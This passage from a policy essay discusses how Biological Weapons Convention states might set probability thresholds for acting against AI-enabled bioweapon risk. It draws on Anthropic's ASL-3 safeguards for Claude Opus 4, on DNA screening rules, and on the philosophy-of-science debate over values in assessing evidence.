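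Some measures would reduce this conflict because they also serve Article X. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that, in the near term, the main defence against AI-related threats is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. Help with diagnosing diseases and responding to outbreaks would be useful even if AI turned out to add very little, and developing countries have asked for more of it. Under the rule, the benefits against natural disease reduce a measure's net cost. If a measure cost 1 and these benefits were worth 0.7, the threshold would fall from 4 to 1.2 per cent.

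DNA screening is a harder case. The Belfer Center called the lack of binding rules for all private American suppliers a major gap. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire listed a report in *Science* on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts had welcomed the rules with some reservations. Screening every customer the same way would be easier to defend in Geneva than a list of countries to refuse.

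### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic faced a similar decision when it released Claude Opus 4, which it had not shown to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company adopted its ASL-3 protections while it was still testing the model. Opus 4 had clearly done better than its predecessor on some relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had examined before. The company also wanted to practice running the protections before it definitely needed them.

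The measures were fairly narrow. Classifiers blocked a limited range of information, at first only about biological weapons, and Anthropic strengthened its security against theft of the model. It accepted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions and would moderately increase the computing required. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, allowed for removing or adjusting the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

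This was a sensible response to inconclusive evidence, and it resembled the trade agreement's model of a provisional measure with a review. It would be harder to copy in Geneva. A company can switch off a filter when it changes its mind, but if states adopted a common measure by consensus, they would probably need consensus to remove it. Any such measure should therefore have an expiry date. A state could use the date to end a measure that still worked, but states would be more reluctant to accept a measure without one.

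The exemptions are a useful but imperfect precedent for Article X. Anthropic exempted vetted organisations from some of the filters if they had an established relationship with the company, basic security and a record of following its rules. A university that had never dealt with Anthropic would struggle to qualify, however legitimate its research. States could ask for vetting that does not depend on existing ties to a company.

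Outsiders also found it hard to tell what Anthropic had decided. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a forum post, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. In the discussion, a reader asked how a model reaching ASL-3 differed from one being treated as though it had. The two do differ, because a company can take precautions without claiming that the danger is proven. But outsiders have nothing definite to check unless the company publishes what evidence would settle the question and by when.

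Companies also have too little reason to take precautions, because most of the benefit goes to other people. In the example with a threshold of 4 per cent, a company that bore the whole cost but counted only one-twentieth of the averted loss would not act until the probability reached 80 per cent. Reputation and the threat of regulation encourage precautions, and Anthropic did act on much weaker evidence than that. Still, the Belfer Center judged company safeguards to be useful but vulnerable to competitive pressure, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* called for a standing forum to replace ad hoc restraint.

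### Who should set the threshold?

An obvious proposal is for scientists to state probabilities and governments to set thresholds, following the division of work that served the chemical weapons treaty well. Scientists have no special authority to decide how much a country should pay to avoid an epidemic, and diplomats are poor judges of a laboratory trial. A government that opposes a measure could also argue about its cost without attacking the science.

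Philosophers of science have long debated whether scientists can assess evidence without making value judgements. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists who accept a hypothesis have to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report probabilities and let others decide. Heather Douglas later argued that value judgements also enter earlier, when scientists choose their methods and interpret ambiguous data.

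Jeffrey's answer helps with the final step, but Douglas's objection applies to almost everything a BWC committee would do. The committee would have to choose which harms to estimate. If it reported only the chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, a government worried about an attack like the 2001 anthrax letters would learn nothing useful. If it left out low-confidence findings, it would in effect have decided that governments should not act on them.

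Even the choice of period can change how a risk is described. A constant risk of 0.6 per cent a year is "exceptionally unlikely" in the IPCC's terms, but over ten years it adds up to about 5.8 per cent, which is "very unlikely". Both descriptions are correct, but a reader could reasonably take one more seriously than the other.

The objection shows that scientists cannot avoid value judgements altogether, but it does not show that they should set the threshold. States could make many of these value judgements before the committee starts, by listing the harms, time periods, actors and measures it should consider. The committee could then report its members' full range of estimates for each, including low-confidence ones, and explain any omissions. It would still have to judge ambiguous data, but other specialists could check those judgements.

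If the members could not agree on a probability for state programmes, they could still work out the threshold for each measure and report how many of them put the probability above it. To calculate the thresholds, they would need governments' figures for loss and cost. If every estimate fell on the same side of a threshold, the body could give clear advice on that measure despite the inconclusive evidence.

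Governments would also benefit from choosing their thresholds before they see the results. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) called for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Choosing early makes it harder to move the threshold when a result is inconvenient, but a government that published its threshold might feel bound to act on a poor study.

The states could use different thresholds for acting. Under Article IV, each party chooses its own measures, so a country with a large biotechnology industry could require DNA screening at a probability of uplift that another country would ignore. They would need to agree only on common measures, such as shared rules on transfers, and Article X makes agreement on these hardest.
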